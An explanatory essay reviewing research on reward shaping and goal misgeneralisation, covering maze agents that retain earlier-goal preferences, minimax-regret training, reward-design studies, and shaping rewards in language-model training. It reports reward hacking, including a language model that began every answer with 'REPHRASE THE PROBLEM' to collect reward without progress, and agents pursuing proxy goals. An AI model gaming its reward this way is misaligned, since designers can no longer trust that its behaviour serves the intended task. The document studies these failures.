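In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object in random mazes of 8 by 8 squares. The object was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. Reaching it gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, while every other step gave a reward of −0.1.

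Brown and Young trained twelve agents for 3 million steps, each on a single goal with a different combination of colour and shape. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on a second goal, which was always red or black. The main analysis covers the 12 original agents and their 96 copies. Brown and Young also trained 190 agents in mazes that contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward, for a total of 298 agents.

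To test the agents, Brown and Young placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran 100 episodes per pair.

Training on one object at a time gives an agent no reason to have consistent preferences between pairs. Brown and Young checked for consistency by giving every object a score for each agent, with

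chance of choosing A over B = σ(score of A − score of B)

They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. (This figure is an average over all the agents and leaves out near-ties.)

They then averaged the scores of all objects that share a feature, to see which features each agent pursued. Shape usually mattered more than colour, with exceptions such as an agent trained on a red diamond that preferred red objects to diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, the weakest.

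Agents kept preferences from their first goal after training on a second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. Across the agents trained in two stages, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in comparable agents whose first goal lacked them.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and added little preference for the new goal's other feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross ended up with a stronger preference for red, but a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Presumably it already headed for red objects, so it could find the red cross without learning anything about crosses. The training curves fit this explanation.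 Reward often dropped when the goal changed and then quickly recovered, but for some agents it didn't drop because the new goal contained a feature they already pursued. This result is an experimental example of TurnTrout's earlier argument that an established habit can keep other motives from developing.

The persistence did these agents no harm, which limits what it shows, because the second-stage mazes in the main analysis contained only one object. An agent that would still have gone for a blue diamond never met one. Brown and Young also used a single random seed per agent. Their averages cover many combinations of goals, which partly makes up for this, but individual cases deserve less weight, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents differing only in seed could prefer different objects.

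### Predicting the goal from the training

Brown and Young also propose a method, latent policy gradients, for predicting an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

where φ is a list of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest. S is a ten-by-ten table that determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. The predicted chance that the agent reaches the goal is p = σ(v).

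The simulation adjusts w in small steps so as to increase

J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term favours reaching the goal. The second is the entropy, which is largest when p is one half and stops the value from growing for ever. The slope of J is

(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ

It reaches zero when v = 1/τ, so each stage of training raises or lowers the goal's value until it equals 1/τ. The next stage starts with the numbers from the end of the previous one.

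In a simplified case, let S leave every feature separate and equally easy to learn, start all values at 0, and set τ to 0.5. Each goal then has to reach a value of 2. Training on a red diamond gives 1 to red and 1 to diamond. When the goal changes to a red cross, its value is already 1 because of the red, so only 1 is missing, and red and cross each gain half of it:

| Feature | Red cross only | Red diamond, then red cross | Blue diamond, then red cross |
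|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Diamond | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The middle column reproduces all three findings. Diamond persists at 1, red is stronger than after training on the cross alone, and cross is weaker. This agent would choose a black diamond over a black cross 62% of the time, although its latest training was on a cross. Reversing the two stages would swap the values of diamond and cross. In the last column the goals share no features, so their order makes no difference. Brown and Young also saw no strong effect of order in such cases.

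In the real model, all agents share the same S, τ and starting value, which together contain 57 numbers. An outer loop adjusts these numbers until the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible. In the fitted S, the learning speeds are about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. An agent trained on a red cross therefore puts about two-thirds of the goal's value on its shape, while one trained on a red diamond puts slightly more on colour than on shape.

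Brown and Young measure the error by the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, where lower is better:

| Model | All agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same, but all goals trained at once | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same, but only the last goal counts | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance of every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

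No model that adds up feature values could get below 0.125 on all agents, so the method closes about 89% of the gap between guessing and that limit. It also predicts the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, again excluding near-ties.

Knowing the first goal improves the predictions much more than knowing that it came first. Order accounts for about 4% of the improvement over the model with no memory in the first column, and about 21% in the second. Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not fully capture the effects of order. They also tested only one training algorithm, one kind of network and at most two stages.

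### A hint that is later removed

A designer might give a shaping reward early in training and stop once the agent can do the task. None of Brown and Young's agents received one, so applying their results to this case is an inference.

If bonuses behave like first-stage goals, an agent would keep the preference a bonus created after the bonus was removed. Suppose an agent first gets a bonus for touching gold keys, and later gets a reward only for opening gold chests. It might keep seeking keys wherever this did not lower its reward in later training. It might also learn to seek gold in general and largely ignore the shape of the chest.

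Later training could weaken the preference if chasing useless keys wasted time. A distractor in the maze has this effect in the latent model, because raising the chance of reaching the goal also lowers the value of the features that only the distractor has. The designer would therefore need to include useless keys in training after the bonus ends.

Putting the hint somewhere other than the reward might not avoid the problem. The agent started the second stage with the correct reward for its new goal, and only the network's weights still carried the first goal, but their effect persisted. Experience usually corrects a wrong starting entry in a Q-table, but a network that has learned to look for blue diamonds may never get the experience it needs. However, these agents inherited the actor, the critic and the visual features together, and a designer who set only the critic's starting values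 would pass on less.

Existing experiments with fading bonuses don't measure the learned goal. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) compares a method that scales an exploration bonus down to zero with one that keeps the bonus and gradually adds a correction for it. Agents that kept the corrected bonus could sustain higher task returns later in training. The fading method had looked good early on, which the paper attributes to the bonus happening to pass through better sizes as it shrank. These returns don't show whether the agents still sought novelty after the bonus was gone.

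### Training on the mazes where the agent does worst

A designer can also keep the reward the same and change how often the agent encounters situations where the intended goal and a proxy call for different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this mathematically and in small grid worlds.

In their setting, a level is one particular maze, and a policy's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy has regret greater than C on the true goal. If the proxy is "go to the corner", mazes with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels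 and a larger share β of deployment levels.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return over the training levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training finds a policy within ε of the best average. Theorem 1 shows that if α is no larger than ε, one of the policies that training could find pursues the proxy perfectly and falls short of the best deployment return by more than βC. For example, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level. If these levels are 1% of training, it loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best average could produce this policy.

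The alternative is to minimise the regret in whichever levels are worst for the policy. An imaginary adversary picks those levels, so their rarity no longer protects a bad policy. If the mouse that goes to the corner loses 0.8 in even one maze, the adversary can choose that maze every time. Theorem 2 is that a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. This holds because the policy can see which level it is in. Some policy therefore has no regret anywhere, and being within ε of it means losing at most ε in every level. (If the agent can't see the whole level, the guarantee weakens by the regret that no policy could avoid.)

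The theorems use the same ε for both objectives, but coming within 0.02 of the best return in the worst maze is much harder than doing so on average. Training to a smaller ε on the average would also protect the goal, because if the average loss is at most ε, the loss in the distinguishing training levels averages at most ε/α. With α at 1% and ε at 0.0001, that limit is 0.01. Theorem 1 shows only that training could produce the corner policy and doesn't estimate how likely that is.

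Potential-based shaping doesn't change either result, because it cancels out of the regret. A plain bonus doesn't cancel, so an adversary that used the shaped reward would look for levels where the agent fails to collect bonuses.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three 15-by-15 grid worlds. In the first, the proxy was the top-left corner, where the cheese usually lay. In the second, it was a dish that usually held the cheese. The third was a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests at test. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying training mix from none to 10% and, for comparison, also trained on distinguishing levels alone.

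Agents trained on a fixed mix of levels pursued the proxy unless enough of the levels distinguished it from the goal. In the dish world 1% was enough, but in the corner and keys worlds it took about 10%. The agents that pursued the proxy still did well in ordinary levels and earned high proxy return at test, so they could still navigate.

The regret-based methods keep a store of levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train on those. Prioritised level replay fills the store with levels drawn from the original mix. ACCEL, a more flexible method, also randomly edits stored levels and keeps the edited versions if their regret is high. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods prevented the problem when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels. ACCEL with exact regret values was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000.

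Calculating regret exactly requires a program that can solve each maze, which a designer of a harder task wouldn't have. A practical alternative is to estimate regret as the best return the agent has ever achieved in that level minus its recent average. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse on keys and chests than training on the fixed mix. The test levels in that task have few chests, so an agent rarely gets a high return by luck. The estimate of the best possible return is then too low, so a level that the agent plays badly appears to have little regret.

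The methods also need to find distinguishing levels. When the share of these levels is zero, replay has none to store, and the edits in the main experiments couldn't create any. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could create them, ACCEL prevented the problem even when the share was zero. They assume throughout that the reward is correct in these rare levels, where a designer has had the least chance to check it.

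A regret-based adversary doesn't choose unsolvable mazes, because every policy gets the same return in them, so regret is zero. Choosing the levels with the lowest return would be simpler, but it would let the adversary choose levels where even the best policy gets very little.

### Changing the reward with feedback from a language model

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), Nait El Barj and Sautory tried to correct a learned goal by changing the reward partway through training. They used Langosco and colleagues' maze game, placed the cheese within a square region in the top-right corner, and varied the region's size. They assumed that the designer either can't change the training mazes or doesn't have the true reward for other mazes.

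The researchers trained an agent on the ordinary reward for 50 million of 75 million steps, then paused training. They showed 300 of the agent's paths to the language model GPT-4 Turbo and asked how the goal might fail to carry over to other settings. In 80% of queries, the response identified the problem that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. Following the model's suggestion to vary the location, the researchers ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and collected 158 paths, but they didn't train it in those mazes.

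GPT-4 Turbo chose the better path in each of 1,800 pairs of these paths. It slightly favoured whichever path came second, so the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a reward model on the choices, then finished training the agent in the original mazes, using the new reward instead of the old one.

The method raised the test reward for seven of the ten region sizes and matched the ordinary reward for the other three. The gain was largest at size 4. At size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, the method made no difference. Nait El Barj and Sautory think the new reward penalised going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In the size-1 mazes the cheese was never elsewhere, so the penalty would never apply. As with level replay, the training has to include some situations where the two goals call for different actions.

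For regions smaller than 4, an equal mix of the new and old rewards did no better than the old reward alone. According to Nait El Barj and Sautory, the penalties were too rare and too mild to have much effect alongside the ordinary reward.

The language model could supervise a task that it usually failed at itself. It solved only 10% of the mazes, but it correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese 77% of the time, in a set where half the paths did. Newer models have long since replaced it, and general searches turned up no follow-up to the experiment.

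The experiment shows that changing the reward while keeping the training mazes the same can change behaviour in new mazes. But the designers intended the new reward to change the goal, whereas a shaping reward is meant to keep the goal the same.

### The missing comparison

A short search found no experiment that trains otherwise identical agents with a plain bonus, potential-based shaping or changed starting values, and then tests which goal each group pursues in new situations. This may be partly because of how researchers usually evaluate shaping. According to Bahrpeyma, they train the agent on the task reward plus the shaping reward, then judge it by the task reward alone. That evaluation reveals an unintended goal only if the goal lowers the task reward in the test environment.

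*From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to this kind of experiment. It compared four schedules: no shaping, potential-based shaping throughout, shaping added after an initial period without it, and shaping only at the start. The potential rose as the agent got closer to the goal. In the last two schedules, the switch came between about one-twelfth and one-quarter of the way through training.

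Two of their tests involved new situations. In one 3D maze, the walls had textures the agent had never seen. In another, the agent had to reach three goals, one of which hadn't appeared in training. Adding shaping after the initial period gave the best results in both. For one of the three goals, agents trained this way scored up to 81.9, compared with 67.3 with shaping throughout and 64.9 with none.

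Shaping only at the start gave no lasting advantage. For all three goals and all three switching times, it scored slightly below no shaping, though the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. On a robot-arm task, shaping only at the start and no shaping both scored 0, while shaping throughout scored about 64. The early shaping may have ended before the agents learned anything from it.

Park and colleagues attribute the advantage of late shaping to the free exploration before it, as when rats learn a maze before there is any food in it. Their comparison doesn't fully isolate the reward schedule, because each stored step in the published algorithm keeps its original reward. After a switch, the agent therefore learns from a mixture of shaped and unshaped steps.

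More importantly, the experiments measured how well agents reached the goal, but not what the unsuccessful agents did instead. An agent that gets lost can score the same as one that heads competently for the wrong place. The experiments also had no group with changed starting values.

A direct test wouldn't need large computers. Four groups of agents could train in the same mazes, one with no hint, one with a plain bonus, one with a potential and one with a head start. Each agent would then face pairs of objects, as in Brown and Young's tests. With about 93 agents per group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of agents that prefer a proxy, at the usual 5% significance level. All 372 runs would take about ten days one after another if each took 40 minutes, as in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small maze.

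If the program gives the critic a head start by adding a fixed potential to its output, that group would have the same learning errors as the group with potential-based shaping, by Wiewiora's equivalence, so there would be nothing to compare. Training the critic in advance to predict the potential would instead put the hint into weights that later learning can change. The designer would also have to decide whether the actor shares those weights, because the actor and critic shared visual features in Brown and Young's agents.

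## Studies of how people design rewards

Researchers who study learned goals usually pick a task whose correct reward they already know. Designers with a new task have to write the reward themselves, and most do it by trial and error. They propose a reward, train an agent, look at what it does, then adjust the reward and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

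### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward that works well in one learning set-up also works in another. They used a small game called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent moves on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks.

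A reward in this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

[hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]

The true measure of success is [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives 1 for every step without hunger.

Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards, ten agents for each. They ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent without hunger over all of training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. The new rankings barely resembled the old ones. Between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, the rank correlation was 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that about 54% of pairs of rewards were in the same order in both rankings, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. In a smaller test with 107 rewards and four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08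 to 0.25.

Some of this disagreement has causes other than the algorithm. A different discount factor can change which policy is optimal, and chance differences between runs lower any correlation. But the learning rate doesn't change the optimal policy, and the largest gaps remained when Booth and colleagues repeated the training 1,000 times. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents averaged about 6 steps without hunger per episode at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 47 at 0.8.

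Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely and does worse on new data. A designer who works by trial and error keeps whatever change makes the test agent learn faster. The change may make up for a low learning rate, poor exploration or a bias toward immediate rewards, none of which is part of the task. The reward is then fitted to that algorithm and may no longer describe what the designer wants.

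In the corridor, a bonus of 0.5 for each step right does no harm to an agent with a discount factor of 0.8, because entering G from C is worth 1.5 and shuttling between B and C is worth about 1.11. A designer who tested only that agent would keep the bonus. With a discount factor of 0.9, shuttling is worth 2.37, so a more far-sighted agent does best by never reaching G.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

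Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward for Hungry Thirsty. All had done research on or with reinforcement learning or passed an in-depth course on it, and most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and would earn a $10 bonus if their agent was among the ten best.

To judge whether a reward specified the task correctly, Booth and colleagues used value iteration to compute the best policy under it, with the participant's own discount factor. They counted the reward as valid if that policy achieved as many steps without hunger as the best policy for the true measure, wherever the food and water were. 83% of the experts' rewards were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were when the two were as far apart as possible.

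One of the rewards that failed was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 per step, although it is always hungry. If the food is three steps away, going back and forth between food and water averages about 0.62 per step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent often becomes thirsty on the way and has to turn back, and the average falls to about 0.39. The best policy is then to stay at the water and never eat. A designer who tested the reward only with the food nearby would not have noticed the problem.

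Most experts (83%) chose their reward values by ranking how good each state was. One reasoned that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry, and gave a hungry agent 0.3 for not being thirsty. The best policy under that reward is to drink forever, even though quenching thirst matters in this game only because it allows the agent to eat. Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards add up over time.

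Nearly all participants (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the true measure. In the test with 107 rewards, the true measure was the best reward for two of the four algorithms.

The study also reports that 68% of experts overfitted their reward (15 of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts). This figure is weaker because of how overfitting was tested. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward a participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted overfitting if a discarded reward beat the submitted one by 20,000 steps without hunger on any of the three, which is only 4 steps per 200-step episode over 5,000 episodes. They also left out the participant's own algorithm, so the test can't distinguish a reward fitted too closely to that algorithm from a poor choice of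 reward. Some cases were extreme, though. One participant discarded a reward that gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode with one of the standard algorithms, and submitted one that gave 0.2.

Value iteration shows what a perfect optimiser would do, which may differ from what a trained agent pursues. An agent trained on [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] with the food nearby might learn to go to the food and eat, and might still do so when the food is far away, in which case its goal would be closer to the intended task than its reward is. Booth and colleagues didn't test for this.

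### Rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards that researchers had designed for 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every such paper they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues and some from respected driving research venues. They picked 10 arbitrarily for closer study and wrote to the researchers for missing details.

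They applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four shows a flaw in the reward, while the others are warning signs.

| What the check looks for | Finding |
|---|---|
| Shaping with no guarantee or argument that it is safe | 13 of 19 papers shaped the reward; of the 8 studied closely, none discussed a guarantee |
| Outcomes ranked differently from how people rank them | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
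| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 rewards |
| Loopholes that agents learn to exploit | No catastrophic ones, one subtle one |
| Missing outcomes | No count |
| The same outcome counted twice | No count |
| Design by trial and error | All 8 papers whose researchers described their process |
| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

Deciding whether a reward is shaped takes some judgement when a paper doesn't discuss shaping, and Knox and colleagues did not include two arguable cases in the 13. The clear cases included rewards for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes or straying from the centre of the lane. The behaviour these encourage usually goes with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

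The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how a ranking can go wrong. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 for being fully on the pavement, 2 for being fully in the other lane, and 0.00002 for total collision damage. Knox and colleagues compared three trips on a one-kilometre route, without discounting:

| Trip | Progress | Speed | Wrong lane | Damage | Total |
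|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Drives well, then crashes halfway | 500 | 3 | −2 | −0.00002 | 501 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for crash damage equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress, so a car that crashes on every trip scores far better than one that never leaves.

The safe trip still scores highest, so the reward favors safe driving for an agent capable of it. The wrong ranking matters for agents that can't drive safely, which includes every agent early in training and a good agent in a snowstorm. Testing only the optimal policy could miss this fault, because it lies in how the reward ranks imperfect policies.

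The two rewards that ranked the crash below parking still allowed a great deal of risk. One of them, for crossing junctions, gives −10 for a collision, 1 for success and −0.01 per time step. Under the assumptions of Knox and colleagues, a crash is worth −10.1, waiting until time runs out −1, and a successful crossing 0.8. Driving then beats waiting as long as the car makes about five successful crossings for every crash. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the estimated record of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where that standard doesn't apply.)

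These calculations concern only the rewards. Knox and colleagues didn't train any driving agents, and they note that most of the papers with shaped rewards that they studied closely didn't compare agents by the return they earned. When an agent in one of those papers crashes often, a reader can't tell whether it is exploiting a bad reward or hasn't learned to drive, and has even less basis for judging what it would pursue on unfamiliar roads.

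### Why designers shape anyway

Designers can reply that shaped rewards often work in practice and sparse ones often fail. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason sparse rewards are less common in practice, although they are simple to understand. The experiments on learning speed support this, since many robot-arm agents trained without shaping never reached their goal. Hungry Thirsty is an easier task, so the finding that experts shaped its rewards needlessly may not apply to harder ones.

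The same reply applies to crashes. For the CARLA reward to favour staying parked over driving with more than one crash per 100,000 trips, the penalty for a crash would have to be about 100 million. A beginner that crashes on most trips would correctly learn from such a penalty that it shouldn't drive, and never improve. A mild penalty keeps it practising, but this is overfitting again, because the penalty suits an agent that drives badly and is too lenient once the agent drives well.

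Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start the agent with a better policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. They note that the original optimal policies are restored once the shaping ends. The agent might still keep some of what it learned in the meantime, since Brown and Young's agents kept preferences from an earlier stage of training.

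Knox and colleagues also repeat the common advice to reward outcomes and not ways of achieving them, for which they cite two standard textbooks, one of them by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. (Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto break the rule in their own book, by adding a bonus for exploration to one agent's reward.)

Outcomes can also be hard to score. Suppose the reward is the share of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although most passengers would prefer the second taxi.

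Both research groups recommend keeping two rewards. Booth and colleagues advise designers to use one reward to specify the task and another to help the algorithm learn, and to treat the second as a setting of the algorithm. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends writing the task reward first, without shaping, and then tracking both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the task return falls, the shaping is at fault. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for the shaping reward because that reward is part of the solution. They would change the task reward only if the designer had learned something new about the task's requirements by observing the agent.

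### Checking a reward before training

More recently, Muslimani and colleagues proposed a score meant to detect bad rewards without training an agent on each one. It compares a person's ranking of a set of outcomes with the reward's ranking. Suppose a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes one time in ten then averages 4, more than the parked car gets, but most people would rather it stayed parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of outcomes and differ on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score in tasks without an end, as long as the outcomes in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

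In their user study, 11 practitioners compared pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty, drawn from Booth and colleagues' collection. They picked the reward that produced better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the numbers, and at least 93% of the time when they also saw the scores. The scores were unusually helpful, however, because the "expert" ranking behind them came from the true measure of success, which is missing in real design work.

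*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a second study, which used human judgements and a harder task. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the score and 20% otherwise. The size of that gap is very uncertain because the groups had only six and five people. Tuning was still slow, taking 44 adjustments per person with the score and 50 without.

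Muslimani and colleagues left out design tools based on language models because the tools need too much training time for an interactive study. Experiments on machine-written shaping rewards have measured how well agents learn, which doesn't show whether such tools help a person state a task correctly.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a process for non-experts. The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters until only basic ones remain, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". This should keep many rewards for mere means out of the reward function. One algorithm then chooses which measurable outcomes to include, and another sets their weights from the designer's comparisons of invented examples. The designer can add shaping terms if the chosen outcomes give the agent too little to learn from. The paper presents the method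 and its theory but does not test it on users.

All these methods check the reward, but an agent trained on a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal. The mouse in the maze game learned to go to the corner, even though its reward would pass the comparison because it ranks paths to the cheese above other paths, as a person would.

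## Evidence from language models

A language model usually receives one reward for a whole response, so nearly every task has the sparse-reward problem. Yang and colleagues divide the sources of that reward into reward models trained on comparisons between responses, fixed rules such as checking a final answer or running a program's tests, and other language models that judge the response.

Many current systems learn from this reward by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the program computes

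advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. If two of four responses are correct, rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. If all four are correct, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Yang and colleagues describe shaping as a way to speed up learning "without substantially altering the optimal policy", but most of the added rewards they list do alter it. Those rewards are for a suitable length, a required format, a particular style or good grammar. A model whose answers lack these qualities no longer has the optimal policy, even if all its answers are correct. Rewards for progress partway through a solution are more like the hints in the corridor.

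Length is a common target because long responses cost more to generate. According to *SmartThinker* (2026), most GRPO-based methods for shortening them use a fixed formula:

reward = accuracy reward + λ × length reward

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes two refinements. LASER gives a bonus only to correct responses within a target length, and S-GRPO gives a smaller reward for a correct answer the later the model stops reasoning. According to the survey, weighting such terms too heavily can displace the main objective.

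With GRPO, a bonus with a small weight can have a large effect, because rewards are normalized within each group of responses. Suppose all four responses in a group are correct and the two shorter ones earn an extra 0.01. Their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, the same as if the two longer ones had been wrong. A bonus of 0.5 would give the same advantages. The weight matters only in groups that mix right and wrong answers. If wrong answers can also earn the bonus, training on a group with no correct response pushes the model toward shorter wrong answers.

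A discount factor below 1 would also favour short responses, as Yang and colleagues point out, though few systems use one. It has the same danger. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, a correct answer is worth 0.61 after 500 tokens and 0.14 after 2,000, so a 500-token guess that is right a quarter of the time would be worth slightly more than a 2,000-token solution that is always right.

### Rewarding progress in a solution

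In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) rewarded models for each step of a mathematical solution, based on how much the step changed the chance of reaching the right answer. To estimate that chance, a second model, the prover, tries many times to complete the unfinished solution. If it succeeds 30% of the time before a step and 50% after it, the step earns 0.2. Running the prover this often takes a lot of compute, so they trained a verifier to predict the result.

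The prover must differ from the model being trained. A policy-gradient algorithm already credits each step with the model's own advantage, so adding that advantage again provides no new information. A very weak prover fails and a very strong one succeeds whatever step it starts from, so neither one's success rate distinguishes good steps from bad ones.

One way to get a suitable prover is to let the model try K times and keep the best result. If the model succeeds with probability q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Suppose one step leaves the model with a 2% chance of success and another leaves it with 10%. If K is 4, the prover's chances are about 8% and 34%, so the gap grows from 8 percentage points to about 27. But if the model's chances are 30% and 50% and K is 32, the prover almost always succeeds after either step and the gap nearly disappears.

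Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. With progress rewards, accuracy on test problems rose by 11% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger. That was over 7% more than with rewards for the final answer alone, and the models reached the higher accuracy about six times faster. They also solved some problems that the starting model had failed in 256 attempts. (The comparison is by training iterations, and the verifier needs its own training on sampled solutions first.)

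Each of these rewards is the change in a potential, the prover's chance of success. Over a whole solution, they add up to the final result (1 or 0) minus the prover's chance at the start. If the algorithm credited every step with that total, the progress rewards would only put more weight on the final answer. In Setlur and colleagues' equations, each step instead gets credit for its own progress but not for later steps' progress. This makes the signal more informative, but the potentials no longer cancel.

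The prover's success rate can therefore make the worse step score higher. Suppose the model always succeeds after step X and succeeds 90% of the time after step Y, while the prover succeeds 40% and 70% of the time. With equal weight on both, Y scores 0.2 higher, although X is better for the model. Setlur and colleagues' theory allows for this, since the improvement it guarantees shrinks when the model and the prover disagree strongly. In their experiments, the model overtook its prover within a few updates, and the progress rewards still helped afterward.

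They also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success after each step instead of the change in that chance. The model then began every answer with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover can still solve the problem after that line, so the line earned a high reward without making progress. In one published answer, the model then gives the number of ways to choose 4 people from 25 as 104,005 instead of 12,650.

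This resembles the agent that stays in the middle state because that state has high value, but the cause is different. Setlur and colleagues point out that rewarding the prover's chance of success would give the same update as rewarding progress if training had full information about every possible step. The prover's chance before the step is the same whichever step the model takes, so including it in the reward only adds noise. A better solution would have earned more reward, but the model kept rephrasing throughout training and never found it.

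### Potentials for good reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, reward the quality of a model's reasoning and claim that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. A separate reward model scores the reasoning for things like redundant checking and illogical shortcuts. The reward is

reward = correctness × (1 − α + α × quality)

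where correctness is 0 or 1, quality lies between 0 and 1, and α is 0.2. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1.

The claim can't be right as stated. When only correctness counts, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal. Under the new reward, a correct answer earns less with poor reasoning than with good reasoning, so some of those policies are no longer optimal. A weaker claim holds: a policy that is optimal for the new reward still always answers correctly, provided the model can. If it can't, the ranking of policies can change. Always being right with the worst reasoning earns 0.8, while being right 85% of the time with the best reasoning earns 0.85.

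The proof treats the quality score as a potential and applies the argument of Ng, Harada and Russell. The terms cancel only if the potential is 0 at the end of the response, but there it equals the quality score, so the bonus stays in the total. The potential also depends on whether the final answer will be correct, which the unfinished text doesn't determine.

Setting the final potential to 0 would restore the guarantee but make the method useless, because GRPO credits the whole response at once. A true potential would add the same amount to every response in a group, and subtracting the group average would remove it. An algorithm like this can benefit only from the part of a shaping reward that isn't policy-invariant.

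GRPO also cancels α whenever every response in a group is correct. If four correct responses have quality scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether α is 0.2 or 0.02. The update therefore discourages the last response, which is correct, more strongly than it would a wrong response in a group where half the responses were correct.

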